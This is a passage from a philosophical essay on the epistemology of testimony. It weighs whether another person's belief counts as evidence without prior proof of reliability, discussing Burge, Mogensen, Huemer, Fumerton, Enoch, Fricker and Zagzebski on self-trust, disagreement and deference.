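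3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to.

Nothing in these steps mentions human beings. As Graham points out, they apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob.

On Graham's reading of Burge, the hearer is "entitled", in a technical sense, to believe what she is told if her capacity for understanding and accepting assertions is working properly and would reliably give her true beliefs in normal conditions. She keeps this entitlement even in abnormal conditions, such as when she has unknowingly wandered into a town of habitual liars. Burge's principle therefore does not guarantee that a stranger's word makes a claim more probable where she hears it. In that town, the likelihood ratio of a typical report could be 1 or lower.

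Burge himself raises an obvious objection to the second step, that rational people sometimes have good reasons to lie. He replies that reason has more than one function. It helps people get what they want, but it also serves to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar sets the first function against the second, so he is not fully rational, even if lying is the best thing for him to do. A hearer who has no sign of such a conflict may presume there is none.

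Graham thinks this reply confuses two possible functions of reason. Reason plainly serves to give a thinker true beliefs, whatever she would like to be true. A woman who ignores strong evidence of her husband's affair because the truth would ruin her life is irrational in one way, even if she is happier for it. But it does not follow that reason also serves to pass the truth on to other people. Asserting something is an action, and people weigh reasons for and against actions. Someone who lies to prevent a great harm has decided that one practical reason outweighs another, just as someone might choose a nap over a walk, and neither need be irrational. Burge could answer that assertions, unlike naps, express beliefs, which are supposed to be true. Graham accepts that assertions express beliefs but denies that this makes informing others a function of reason.

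He has two further doubts, which would remain even if nobody ever lied. One is that a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's sense of danger may give many more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. So even if reason had the function of informing others, it might not do so reliably. The other doubt is about perception. Much of what people tell each other is what they have seen, so Burge needs it to be true *a priori* that perception is reliable in normal conditions. He once believed this, but gave it up in a 2003 paper. He now calls it a "complex and deep issue" whether a rational being who uses perception, and can correct it by reasoning, is necessarily reliable.

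Graham nevertheless accepts the Acceptance Principle and thinks that speakers are in fact mostly sincere. If he is right, hearers are entitled to believe strangers because of contingent facts about human social life. Burge's principle would then have the same kind of support as Foley's.

*The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) raises a different objection, that Burge's view cannot distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones, such as believing a claim because someone with no authority on the subject makes it. Burge can reply that a hearer who knows the speaker has no expertise may have a stronger reason not to accept his claim. But that does not help a hearer who has no idea whether the speaker has expertise. An egoist will think she should find out before accepting his claim, at least if the question takes expertise to answer.

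### The A Priori Parity Argument

Mogensen (2016), in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, returns to self-trust but drops Foley's appeal to shared origins and similar minds. He calls his version the A Priori Parity Argument and applies it only to moral intuitions. He uses "intuition" to mean a verdict that seems true to someone who hasn't reasoned her way to it, as when she reads about a runaway trolley and it seems to her that diverting it is permissible.

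People rely on their own moral intuitions without first collecting evidence that these are reliable. Mogensen argues that one's own intuitions and someone else's cannot fundamentally differ in this respect. So if a person knows that someone else has a moral intuition, she has a prima facie reason to believe it. Other things being equal, that reason is as strong as if the intuition were her own. He calls this principle Parity of Trust.

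Parity of Trust and Foley's priority thesis have different consequences for disagreement. Suppose two colleagues read a new thought experiment and have opposite intuitions. Neither has any further argument, or any reason to think the other more likely to be mistaken. Foley's priority thesis would let each keep her own view. Under Parity of Trust, each has equally strong reasons on both sides, so both should suspend judgement.

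The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood raises an objection that does not treat anyone as special. He thinks the important difference is between having an intuition and knowing that someone has one. A person can base a belief directly on her own intuition, but she can only learn that someone else has one. She may therefore trust her own intuition without being required to trust the other person's. If she could somehow base her beliefs directly on the other person's intuitions, she could trust them too.

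Mogensen replies with a case about one person at two times. A woman reads about a trolley that will kill five people unless she diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits one person on the loop. It strikes her that she may divert it. After a cigarette break, she reads the case again just as carefully, and now it strikes her that she may not. On Wedgwood's view, she may side with her present intuition because she only remembers the earlier one. Mogensen thinks she should suspend judgement. If so, an intuition can count by default even for someone who merely knows about it.

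Wedgwood is willing to favour present intuitions over future ones. If he learned that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral judgement was going to get worse. Mogensen agrees but gives a different reason. Wedgwood knows a good deal about his present state of mind and nothing about what will happen to him, so he has reason to suspect that his future judgement is at fault. The woman with the cigarette has no such reason to prefer one of her intuitions to the other.

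Mogensen still has to explain why a person should extend this trust beyond her own past and future to other people. He adapts a case from Derek Parfit. A dying woman learns that surgeons will transplant half of her brain into another body, and that the resulting person will think it permissible to divert the trolley. If they also transplant the other half into a third body, then on a common view of identity neither of the two survivors will be her. If only her own intuitions counted by default, news of the second operation would cancel her reason to believe that diverting the trolley is permissible, which Mogensen finds bizarre.

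Perhaps psychological continuity matters instead of identity, since both survivors would inherit the original person's memories and character. But believing what a speaker says creates a slight psychological connection with them. A gullible listener could then gain reasons to trust a speaker just by repeatedly believing her without reason, which Mogensen thinks is absurd.

He sees no other relation that could justify favouring oneself, but similarity of faculties seems to be such a relation. Both survivors would have the dying woman's moral sense, so the second operation would make no difference. And a listener does not acquire a speaker's faculties by believing her. If similarity is what matters, a person has less reason to trust someone whose moral sense works very differently from her own, and the argument becomes a version of Foley's.

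### From what people say to what they believe

These arguments would extend default trust further than Foley's does. Coady's argument covers any community that makes reports in a shared language, Burge's covers any rational speaker, and Mogensen's covers anyone who has moral intuitions. Reid's covers only human beings, but it lets a listener trust a speaker without first comparing herself with him.

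None of them settles what to make of Anonymous's list. Reid's principle of veracity connects people's words with their thoughts, but a person who says exactly what he thinks may still be wrong. The list already gives Anonymous's real beliefs, so the principle adds nothing. In the *Essays*, Reid distinguishes testimony from judgement. A witness in court testifies to what he saw, whereas someone who gives his opinion on a scientific question expresses a judgement. The same book includes a first principle that people owe some regard to human testimony on matters of fact, and even to human authority on matters of opinion. That comes close to universalism about belief, but Reid does not derive it from the two dispositions.

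Mogensen's argument does not depend on anyone saying anything, but it concerns intuitions, and he leaves open whether it extends beyond morality. Anonymous's view about the tower is not a moral intuition. Even an entry about a moral question might record a view that Anonymous worked out by argument or picked up from a friend, rather than an intuition.

Burge's argument looks easier to adapt. A hearer needs a speaker to be both sincere and competent, and the list removes any doubt about sincerity, so a universalist could drop the disputed claim that reason serves to inform others. But Burge's case for competence relies partly on rational people keeping quiet about things they are in no position to judge. People have opinions about many such things, and Anonymous's list includes the ones he would never have said aloud. Coady's argument has a similar gap, since beliefs that nobody reports don't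 help teach a child what words mean.

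## The case for requiring evidence of reliability first

In its most plausible form, egoism is compatible with nearly all of our everyday reliance on other people. An egoist can believe her doctor, a train timetable and a passer-by who tells her the time. But egoists hold that we should trust others because our own experience has given us reason to, and that without such experience, other people's beliefs would give us no reason to share them.

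### Starting from one's own appearances

Michael Huemer defends this view in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, a summary of a chapter he published in 2011. He takes the idea of an agent-centred norm from ethics. Under such a norm, a person should value a situation differently depending on whether she or someone else is involved in it, even when nothing else differs. For example, most people think it is usually wrong to kill an innocent person, even to stop two other people from killing innocent people.

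Huemer asks whether there are similar norms for belief. Suppose having a certain intuition would give a person prima facie justification for a belief. Under "agent-neutrality", knowing for certain that someone else has the intuition gives her the same degree of justification. Under "agent-centredness", it sometimes gives her less, or none. To keep the comparison fair, Huemer assumes that she has no more reason to doubt the other person's reliability than her own.

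He thinks that justification is entirely agent-centred at the most basic level. If something appears true to a person, and she has no specific grounds for doubting the appearance, she has at least some justification for believing it. All other justification comes from this source. The fact that something appears true to someone else is not in itself a reason for her to believe it.

He argues for treating a person's own appearances differently from other people's beliefs because a demand for evidence of reliability leads to a regress only in the first case. Suppose a person had to show that her own appearances were reliable before she could rely on them. She could gather the evidence only through further appearances, which she would have to check first, and so on without end, so she would never have a justified belief. But she can check other people's reliability with her own eyes and memory,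 so requiring evidence about them doesn't start a regress.

Most people meet this requirement on many subjects. Anyone who has lived among other people knows that when someone seems to see a squirrel, there is almost always one in front of him. Learning that he had such an experience therefore gives her good reason to think a squirrel was there. Huemer thinks the same goes for other kinds of judgement. He expects a person to find that many people are at least as reliable as she is in many areas, and that she should sometimes defer to them. In practice, he says, people should mostly behave much as an agent-neutralist would.

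So Huemer's egoist can give Anonymous some credit straight away, at least for an entry about a squirrel, because she knows a lot about people even though she knows nothing about Anonymous in particular. Foley would also give him credit because of facts about people. But Huemer requires evidence that people tend to get such things right, whereas Foley requires only evidence that they resemble someone who already trusts herself.

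The regress argument supports only part of Huemer's view. It shows that a person may rely on her own appearances without checking them first, but not that she may rely on nothing else in this way. A universalist can let her rely on other people's beliefs too without starting a regress. Being able to check a source also does not oblige a person to check it. A woman who keeps a diary could look up what she did last Tuesday, but she may trust her memory without doing so.

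Fricker's account of reliance suggests a way to fill this gap. In her sense, to rely on something is to take it as true when making plans, so that the plans are likely to succeed only if it is true. A driver who passes the last petrol station relies on having enough petrol. Fricker calls reliance without adequate evidence "epistemic faith" and thinks it is generally unwise. She makes an exception when people cannot avoid it or have no better option, as when someone fleeing a predator must cross a rickety bridge or be eaten. Self-trust falls under this exception because nobody can avoid relying on her own faculties, but trusting a stranger about the age of a church tower does not, because the reader can leave the question open.

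A universalist can accept all of this and still trust Anonymous. She thinks his belief is itself some evidence about the tower, so relying on it is not epistemic faith. To rule out her view, an egoist has to explain why a belief is not evidence until something else shows that the believer is reliable.

### The unstated premise

Richard Fumerton sets out the traditional explanation in *The Epistemic Role of Testimony*. A listener who says that she believes something because Jones told her has left out part of her reasoning. In full, it looks something like this:

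1. Jones said that P in certain conditions, which include his qualifications and the circumstances in which he spoke.
2. People who say such things in such conditions are usually right.
3. So P.

People often leave out premises in this way. A woman who finds her window broken and her valuables missing will give these as her reasons for thinking someone has robbed her. But she also relies on knowing that glass seldom shatters by itself and that her friends do not break in to borrow things. Similarly, red litmus paper indicates an acid only to someone who has reason to connect the colour with acidity. On the traditional view, Jones's word works like the litmus paper, and the listener needs a reason to accept the second premise as well as the first. The same reasoning would apply to Anonymous if "believes" replaced "said".

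Fumerton also defends a more general principle. To be justified in believing a conclusion on the basis of evidence, a person must be justified in believing that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. An astrologer, for instance, has no reason to connect the positions of the planets with anyone's love life. Fumerton admits that this example is not decisive, because the astrologer probably relies on an unstated premise about planets and human affairs, and the trouble may just be that he has no support for it. Fumerton still finds the principle plausible, because someone who cannot see that a conclusion follows from her premises does not come to know it by inferring it.

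The comparison with litmus paper is plausible for a listener who consciously reasons from what someone believes, but it assumes that a stranger's belief is more like litmus paper than like a memory. Few people think a woman must establish that her memories are usually accurate before she may believe she had eggs for breakfast. Some of the philosophers Fumerton opposes want to treat testimony as a basic source, like memory, and his reconstruction of the listener's reasoning does not show that they are wrong.

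Even if the second premise is necessary, it can be very broad. Fumerton imagines landing on Mars with the first expedition and finding the words "There is a mountain nearby" etched into a rock. He would take the words to mean what they mean in English, since the match would otherwise be an incredible coincidence, and he says he would probably think there was a decent chance that a mountain was nearby. He would know even less about the writer than the reader knows about Anonymous. If a traditional internalist can reasonably give that writer some credit, he can meet the demand for a second premise without knowing anything about the individual.

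### Having an intuition and knowing about one

Ralph Wedgwood gives another reason to treat one's own mind differently, based on the difference between having an intuition and merely knowing about someone else's. In *The moral evil demons* (2010), he starts from the view that how rational a person is depends only on her own mental states, which include her present intuitions. If an act strikes her as cruel, she can conclude that it is wrong without first considering how reliable her intuition is. Wedgwood concludes that she may have a "fundamental trust" in her own intuitions that does not extend to other people's.

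The demons of Wedgwood's title are influences, such as culture or upbringing, that cause systematic moral error and can't be detected. Two people who disagree deeply about morality may have no way to tell which of them such an influence has misled. Wedgwood thinks that learning of the disagreement may make it rational for a person to become less confident, but that she may keep her belief if her own coherent intuitions support it.

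Wedgwood is right that nobody can reason directly from an intuition she does not have. But her belief about someone else's intuition is one of her own mental states, and it can guide her reasoning directly even if she has no evidence that the other person is reliable. The reader could go straight from "Anonymous thinks the tower is older" to "the tower is probably older", without a premise about Anonymous's record. Wedgwood's view of rationality does not forbid this. An egoist needs a reason to think that this step is worse than the step from one's own intuition to a belief, and the difference between the mental states they start from does not seem to be enough.

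Wedgwood's asymmetry matters most when people disagree. Mogensen thinks that people should trust each other's moral intuitions by default, and argues that a brute conflict of intuitions requires them to suspend judgement only if they should trust each other in this way. So if they need not, two colleagues with opposite intuitions and no further arguments may both keep their views.

### "What is so special about you?"

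Huemer considers the challenge that agent-centred norms let a person treat her own experiences as better evidence than someone else's identical experiences, so she seems to think that she is special. An ethical egoist faces a similar challenge. She can answer that everyone should serve their own interests, and that she does not expect anyone else to serve hers. An epistemic egoist can likewise say that everyone should start from their own appearances, which does not single out any one person's mind.

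The reply is that interests may be relative to persons, but truth is not. A pay rise can be good for one person and bad for another, but whether the tower is older than the nave does not depend on who is judging. If two people have many conflicting intuitions, at most one of them is reliable. So someone who always sides with her own intuitions implies that she is the most reliable person in the world.

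Suppose two people give opposite answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. One of them keeps all her answers and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to be right. She should then expect the other person to be right about only ten of the questions, although she may have no evidence about him except that he disagrees with her.

Huemer can reply that starting from one's own appearances does not mean always siding with oneself. A person uses her appearances to find out who is reliable, and she will normally discover that plenty of people are at least as reliable as she is, so she should often defer to them. Huemer believes that people usually have good reason to trust others' judgement but dogmatically refuse to because they are attached to their existing beliefs. This reply accepts that truth is the same for everyone and adds only that people may have different evidence about it.

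That is a good answer for anyone with ordinary experience of other people, but it does not help someone who has no evidence about the person she disagrees with. Huemer accepts that two people in that position could each know that the other's belief is justified and still disagree. He suggests this may sometimes happen with philosophical intuitions, though he thinks it is rare. If it happened with all 100 questions, each person would have to think the other was nearly always wrong, while knowing that the other had just as good a reason to think the same about her.

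The rejoinder applies only when people disagree. If the reader has no opinion about the tower and ignores Anonymous's entry, she is not claiming to be more reliable than he is, because she makes no claim about the tower. So the rejoinder gives her no reason to count his opinion.

### Enoch's argument from the first-person standpoint

David Enoch thinks that a disagreement can itself be a reason to trust the other person less. Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, sets out and criticises his argument, using a disagreement about a chocolate mousse. In a version of that case, Ruth and Solomon have found each other equally good judges of chocolate, which makes them "epistemic peers" on the subject. Ruth thinks that the mousse contains a chocolate called Guanaja, and Solomon thinks that it contains Caraïbe. Enoch's argument would go as follows:

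1. Ruth cannot assess Solomon's reliability without using her own faculties.
2. A significant part of her evidence about him is therefore his record as she sees it.
3. As she sees it, he is wrong about the mousse, and this is evidence that he is less reliable than she is.
4. So she should now trust herself more than him, unless she has some specific reason not to, such as being drunk.

One objection is that Solomon could say the same about Ruth. Enoch replies that Ruth trusts Solomon less because the mousse contains Guanaja and Solomon thinks it does not. The disagreement alone, Enoch argues, would count equally against both of them. He accepts that this reply begs the question, but he thinks people must beg some questions in this way to avoid radical scepticism.

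The philosopher Fabienne Peter objects that the mistake may be Ruth's. On Enoch's behalf, Lee suggests that this confuses Ruth's standpoint with an onlooker's. An onlooker who has not tasted the mousse cannot tell who is wrong, but Ruth has tasted it, and her evidence favours Guanaja. Lee rejects this defence because Ruth knows, from her own standpoint, that her palate sometimes misleads her and that Solomon thinks she is wrong. Until now she has found them equally reliable, so she has no reason to think that the mistake is more likely to be his. Lee concludes that Enoch's argument works only for the very few people who do not realise that they are fallible or that the other person thinks they are wrong.

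Lee's objection is convincing, and the way Ruth scores Solomon is also a problem. Suppose they each identify 100 chocolates, and Solomon gets all of them right while Ruth gets 90 right. If she marks his answers against her own, she will give him 90 and herself 100, and she will never discover that he is better, however good he is. If she checks both sets of answers against the wrappers instead, she will still be relying on her own eyes, so her first-person standpoint is just as unavoidable, but she will see that Solomon is the better judge.

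Enoch is right that everyone has to decide whom to trust from her own standpoint. A universalist does this too, since she uses her own judgement to decide whether there is a defeater. Egoism needs the further claim that other people deserve no credit until they earn it. Enoch's argument does not support that claim, because it begins with someone who has already earned trust and concerns only when he should lose some of it.

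### Fricker's conditions for deferring

Even if other people do start at zero, an egoist has to say how they earn credit. Fricker proposed a rule in 2006. She distinguishes "weak deference", which is accepting someone's opinion when one has no strong opinion of one's own, from "strong deference", which is giving up a firm opinion and adopting someone else's. A listener should defer weakly just when she meets these conditions:

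- **She has grounds for believing that the speaker is an expert.** It is not enough that he is one.
- **Her grounds are empirical.** They come from what she has found out about the world, rather than from a general presumption in favour of other people.
- **His expertise is about the topic in question.** A good chemist may know nothing about church towers.
- **She has no defeater.**

She should defer strongly when she also has empirical grounds for believing that he is *more* expert than she is. Both rules are requirements, so a listener who meets the conditions is not free to ignore the expert.

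Fricker interprets expertise broadly. It can come from training, research, carefulness, the company someone keeps, or just where they have been. Someone who has been standing at a bus stop for ten minutes is, in this sense, an expert on whether a bus has just gone. The listener does not need to share the expertise or be able to test it. Fricker says she can trust her doctor because she knows the doctor went to an excellent medical school, although she did not go there and cannot diagnose anything. So she can have evidence that the doctor is more reliable than she is without having checked any of the doctor's diagnoses.

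Most patients know which medical schools are excellent only because other people have told them. This matters because some philosophers claim that hearers cannot generally get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy. Fricker (1994) rejects this claim, and her rule for deferring depends on its being false. If it were true, she explains, people could regularly gain knowledge from testimony only if they did not need such confirmation.

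The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that worry about gullibility is one of the main motives for views like Fricker's. A universalist who believes strangers unless she notices a defeater will believe people who are wrong but show no sign of it. This is a stronger objection to full-weight universalism than to modest universalism. Suppose that three in ten people with an opinion about the tower have read the building accounts and are right, while the other seven have guessed and are right half the time. On average, 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 of the ten will be right. If the question started at even odds, hearing one of them, chosen at random, say that the tower is older would make that 65 per cent likely. As Fricker would insist, that is too low for outright belief, but it is still some evidence, which is what modest universalism claims.

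An egoist can object that these figures are evidence about the believers, which the reader of Anonymous's list does not have. This is true, but it makes the dispute quite narrow. The reader probably has some rough idea of how often people have good grounds for opinions about old buildings. If she may use it, Anonymous's belief can count a little without any evidence about him in particular. An egoist who says she may not use it has to explain why Huemer's egoist may use similar general knowledge about squirrels.

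Fricker also allows people to act on the word of someone they have no reason to believe. In one of her examples, a soldier in a lonely place meets an enemy soldier, who tells him that the right fork in the road leads to safety. He has no reason to trust the man and some reason not to, but following this advice is his only chance. She thinks relying on it is justified as the least bad option, although it takes epistemic faith.

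This is awkward for an egoist who thinks that the man's word is no evidence at all. If both forks are open and the advice makes the right fork no more likely to be safe than the left, it gives the soldier no reason to go right. If the right fork is the only way out, he should take it whatever the man says. So the advice can affect what he should do only if it has some weight as evidence.

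## Does consistency require trusting others as one trusts oneself?

Foley and Zagzebski warn that a person who trusts herself but not strangers risks being inconsistent. Foley does not say exactly which rule such a person would break, so Fricker drafts several and tests each. She calls them bridging principles because each would lead from a fact about oneself to a conclusion about other people. Most start from the belief that one's own faculties are reliable, but the last starts only from the fact that one relies on them.

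### From "I am reliable" to "they are reliable"

The first principle is that if my faculties are reliable, so are those of anyone who resembles me in whatever makes faculties reliable. Fricker finds this compelling, but it doesn't specify who resembles me or in what way. If the resemblance is just that other people also have reliable faculties, the principle means only that reliable people are reliable, and the reference to me is unnecessary.

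A more useful principle must specify particular features. If certain features of mine explain why I am reliable, then anyone else who has them is very probably reliable too, and I may, or should, give that person's beliefs prima facie credit. For example, a woman who knows that she was taught chemistry well at school can infer that someone who went there at the same time probably knows some chemistry. Fricker accepts inferences of this kind, but they depend on what the woman has found out about her school and herself. Someone else might use her faculties just as carefully and discover that nobody around her has the features that make her reliable. So the principle gives no one a reason to trust other people before learning such facts.

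Two further principles would let me infer other people's reliability from my own, without investigating them. One is that if I am reliable, so is every normal member of my species, and the other extends this to every rational thinker. Fricker denies that either is a necessary truth, and she is surely right. The members of a species could all have the same kind of brain and still include only one careful observer for every thousand careless ones. Fricker does think that anything capable of thought and action must get some simple perceptual beliefs right, at least in a suitable environment, but a thinker could do that and still be unreliable overall.

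### Shared equipment and shared upbringing

Foley's case therefore depends on whether the features people share are the ones that make them reliable. He points to their common mental equipment and their common sources. Fricker replies that reliability depends only partly on this equipment, and also on how people train and use it. Her examples are beliefs about what happened at an important meeting and about which laptop is the best value on a small budget. Two colleagues may have equally good eyes and memories, but if only one of them went to the meeting, the other's beliefs about what happened there are likely to be less reliable.

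Fricker agrees with Foley about mundane everyday beliefs, which people can get right with ordinary cognitive abilities. But she says this result is of no interest, because people want help with surprising questions, not obvious ones. She also doubts that we learn that others are right about everyday matters by comparing them with ourselves. As we find out about the world, we get evidence of this at least as often by observing them directly.

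Her concession covers more useful beliefs than she suggests, because a belief that is dull to the person who has it can be valuable to someone else. Rain in the next town is obvious to a man standing there, and a woman about to cycle there would want to know about it. Fricker would say that his location gives him a kind of expertise. But even if the woman knows only that he believes it is raining there, she can reasonably guess that he has seen the rain or heard about it from someone who has, since people seldom form such beliefs without some basis.

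Fricker's point about training also applies to the reader. If ordinary human abilities do not make Anonymous reliable about medieval towers, they do not make her reliable either. Suppose she glances at the church and has a hunch that the tower is older, then learns that he had the opposite hunch after the same sort of glance. If she gives her own hunch some weight and his none, she seems inconsistent. But she can avoid the inconsistency by ignoring both hunches, so consistency alone does not require her to trust him.

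Someone who thinks that her upbringing made her reliable has a reason to trust people who shared it, such as her schoolmates or the members of her profession. Fricker calls this "cliquey epistemic parochialism", and it gives no reason to trust a stranger at the bus stop. Foley can reply that nearly everyone alive has learned from overlapping sources. But the larger the group, the less upbringing its members share. The things nearly everyone learned as a child are mostly mundane, so extending the argument to nearly everyone supports trust only on matters where Fricker has already conceded it.

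A universalist might argue that trust should extend beyond one's own community. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that communities must regard other communities as individuals must regard other individuals. She calls the refusal to do so communal epistemic egoism. One of her reasons is that people seldom notice their own prejudices, which they may have learned from their community, and that outsiders are usually the ones who reveal them.

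That is a good reason to listen to outsiders, but they are useful here because they are different from us. If a local school taught everyone the wrong date for the tower, a visitor might correct the mistake, but another former pupil would not. This gives little support to an argument that bases trust on resemblance. Zagzebski adds that people are rational as human beings and not as members of a particular community, so the way outsiders see us is prima facie trustworthy. But this again appeals to shared human faculties, so Fricker's objection still applies.

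### Treating like cases alike

The second route starts from the fact that the person uses her own eyes and memory whether or not she believes they are reliable. Fricker asks whether this use alone could commit her to trusting other people's eyes and memory.

Actions can be inconsistent with each other, as when someone stays indoors on a hot day to keep cool and then turns on the central heating. Her reason for staying indoors is a reason against turning on the heating. But this inconsistency comes from the beliefs and aims behind her actions. To avoid returning to the first route, a universalist needs a rule that applies to actions whatever beliefs lie behind them. Fricker finds a candidate in the Kantian idea that one must treat like cases alike. Coady (2014), in *Communal and Institutional Trust*, also sees something Kantian in Zagzebski's step from self-trust to trust in others. He thinks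 she can probably defend the step, but does not try to defend it himself.

Fricker illustrates the rule with a primary-school teacher who finds that several pupils have stolen stationery and is not sure whether they deserve punishment or only a reprimand. If she punishes one child, fairness requires her to punish the others too, except any who have a special excuse. She has this obligation even if punishing the first child was a mistake, so it does not depend on her believing that any of them deserves punishment. Similarly, a person who relies on her own faculties would have to rely on anyone else's that were relevantly similar, even if she had no idea whether any of them were reliable.

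Like the first principle, the rule does not specify which people are relevantly similar. An extreme egoist could accept it and still insist that everyone else's faculties are inferior to hers. The rule alone would not prove her wrong, though anyone who knew much about people would find her claim preposterous.

A universalist can fill the gap by claiming that people are on a par, meaning that either all normal human beings are reliable or none is. Anyone who treats herself as reliable must then treat others as reliable too. Fricker doubts that people are on a par, for the reasons she gave earlier, but she also argues that the conclusion would not follow if they were. She returns to the traveller who had to cross a rotten-looking bridge to escape a predator. When the traveller later comes to other bridges that look just as rotten, with nothing chasing her, she can refuse to cross them without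 being inconsistent. Self-trust is likewise excused because nobody can avoid relying on her own faculties. This excuse does not extend to trusting a stranger, since people can avoid relying on his.

The two examples differ because the teacher chose to punish the first child, whereas the traveller was forced onto the bridge. If the head had ordered the teacher to punish that one child or lose her job, it would be much less clear that she had to punish the rest. If self-trust is also forced on people, it is more like the traveller's case than the teacher's original one.

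### Whether self-trust is like crossing the bridge

Fricker admits that the bridge example may work only if people rely on their own faculties because they have no choice. A better reason for self-trust might also justify trusting other people. Zagzebski offers one when she says that self-trust resolves dissonance, or inner conflict. Fricker objects in *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015) that being rational about one's beliefs is different from resolving dissonance, and that the two sometimes conflict.

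A case that four reviewers put to Zagzebski supports this objection. A father has overwhelming evidence that his son has died in a war, but cannot bring himself to believe it. He could restore his peace of mind by giving up everything that conflicts with the belief that his son is alive. Zagzebski replies that he would not be conscientious, because he would be protecting the belief rather than trying to find out whether it was true. He would also have to keep inventing reasons why sources he has always trusted were wrong. This is a good answer, but it means that removing conflict is rational only as part of an effort to find the truth. So the peace of mind that self-trust brings does not by itself show that one's faculties, or anyone else's, deserve trust.

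A universalist can also object that the bridge example misdescribes self-trust. The traveller does not believe the bridge is safe, and crosses only because she will die if she stays. But Zagzebski defines self-trust as the confidence one would have if there were independent proof that one's faculties were reliable. A traveller who crossed with that sort of confidence, and who knew that the same builder had put up all the bridges in the valley with the same timber in the same year, could not consistently call the others unsafe. However, she would then be reasoning from a belief about her own bridge, which is the first route again, and she would have to know that the bridges are alike in what keeps them standing.

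Even if a person thinks others are as reliable as she is, she need not rely on them. Zagzebski's dilemma for the egoist would apply here: either she prefers her own judgement just because it is hers, or she wants the truth and has no good reason to ignore what others believe. But she may have a third motive, fear of being wrong. She may care about truth a great deal and still suspend judgement because she cares more about avoiding error.

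Zagzebski accepts something close to this in her reply to another critic, Arnon Keren. She cites William James's point that people must weigh the value of truth against the disvalue of falsehood, and says that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably withhold belief more often. A cautious egoist can therefore avoid the dilemma, provided she is equally cautious about her own opinions when she has a choice. For example, she cannot require near certainty before believing Anonymous about the tower and then accept her own guess about it.

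### Outright belief and some evidence

Fear of error can justify not believing a stranger outright, but it does not justify denying that his opinion is evidence. Suppose a true belief scores 1 point, a false one loses 3, and suspending judgement scores 0. Believing a claim with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is more than 75 per cent. If a stranger's opinion raises the probability of the tower claim from 50 to 65 per cent, believing it has an expected score of 0.65 − 1.05 = −0.40, so a cautious person should suspend judgement. Someone who deducts only 1 point for a false belief would expect to score 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and should believe it. Both people can still agree that the claim is now 65 per cent likely.

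The bridge analogy suits outright belief better than the small adjustment in confidence that a modest universalist asks for, because crossing a bridge is all or nothing. Fricker notices this weaker reading of universalism but sets it aside and tests the full-weight view.

Her objection to Foley counts most strongly against that view. If reliability on interesting topics varies with training and experience, we have good reason not to believe an unknown person outright. But his opinion can still be some evidence, as it was when three in ten people had read the building accounts and the rest guessed. It would be no evidence only if the guessers were wrong often enough to cancel out the experts. This may happen on topics where a popular misconception misleads most people. A modest universalist who says, as Zagzebski does, that another person's belief *always* gives us some reason to believe the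 same thing must explain those cases, perhaps by calling the misconception a defeater.

Consistency does not settle which topics are like this. I can know that I trust myself, and that other people have minds like mine, without knowing whether guesses about church towers tend to be right. To find that out, I need evidence about those guesses, and an egoist can use the same evidence.

### Whether self-trust comes first

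The argument so far starts from self-trust and adds trust in others. Fricker considers the objection that trust in others is at least as basic as self-trust. If so, neither needs to come from the other, and perhaps either both are justified or neither is. She says this objection would be crushing if it succeeded.

The view that consistency requires trusting others as one trusts oneself has some support. Dobrzeniecki (2016), in *Lindy Trinkaus Zagzebski teoria autorytetu poznawczego. O potrzebie ufania innym*, quotes Zagzebski's remark that before any reflection "we already trust ourselves and our environment, including other people". Coady argues that the "observation" and "experience" to which individualists appeal are nearly always partly other people's. For instance, a woman who says she knows from experience that the village pond freezes most winters may remember seeing it frozen three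 or four times and have heard about the rest.

Fricker replies that by self-trust she means only trust in basic abilities such as seeing, remembering and simple reasoning. The way others treat a person may well shape her idea of who she is, but much less plausibly her ability to see a cup on a table. Fricker cites experiments, described by Paul Harris, in which quite young children rejected what an authoritative adult told them when it conflicted with what they could see. She also says she is asking what justifies people in accepting others' beliefs, whatever order they learned things in, and not how children come by their beliefs. People can also suspend their trust in others, on particular occasions and even in whole kinds of situation, whereas self-trust is inescapable.

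The experiments show that children favour their own eyes when what they see conflicts with what an adult tells them. A universalist can accept this, because it does not follow that children need evidence about an adult before believing something they cannot see for themselves. People can sometimes suspend trust in others, but they can also suspend some of their trust in themselves. A driver in fog stops trusting her eyes, and most people distrust their memories of early childhood. The ability to suspend trust in others is therefore not enough to set it apart from self-trust. Nobody can suspend all self-trust at once, but it is doubtful that an adult could suspend all trust in others either, since she would have to give up most of what she knows about the world beyond her own experience.

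Self-trust and trust in others still differ when someone comes across a new opinion. The reader of Anonymous's list has to use her own faculties, but not his, to decide what to do about his view of the tower. This supports Fricker's claim that trust in a particular stranger is optional in a way that self-trust is not. It is less clear that trust is optional in this way for everything a person absorbed from others before she could question it.

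### Respect as a reason for belief

Fricker suspects that a link between self-trust and trust in others appeals to people for a moral reason. Someone who accepts a chocolate on some days and refuses it on others, for no reason, is treating like cases differently, but nobody minds. It does matter whether a teacher treats her pupils alike, because they have a worth of their own and she owes them fair treatment. Fricker concludes that treating like cases alike matters only when those affected have such worth. If so, a universalist who relies on this rule is really thinking that she owes other people the same respect she gives herself, and that this includes taking their beliefs as prima facie credible.

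Some of what Zagzebski says fits this diagnosis. She compares the universalist's attitude to a presumption of innocence and praises it for making people see others as basically equal to themselves and as partners in the search for truth. On Dobrzeniecki's reading, she thinks an egoist who claims a privileged position for herself violates the ideal of equality, which modern people value as much as autonomy. This kind of equality sounds more like a moral ideal than a finding about how often people are right.

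But the rule can matter even where nobody's dignity is at stake. If a cook has two thermometers of the same make, and relies on one but ignores the other for no reason, her choice is arbitrary, and this affects what she should believe about the temperature. Fricker could answer that the cook is inconsistent because of what she believes about that make of thermometer, and Fricker allows inferences from beliefs of that kind. This seems right, and it means that a universalist would need to appeal to respect only where she lacks good grounds for thinking that people are alike in the relevant way.

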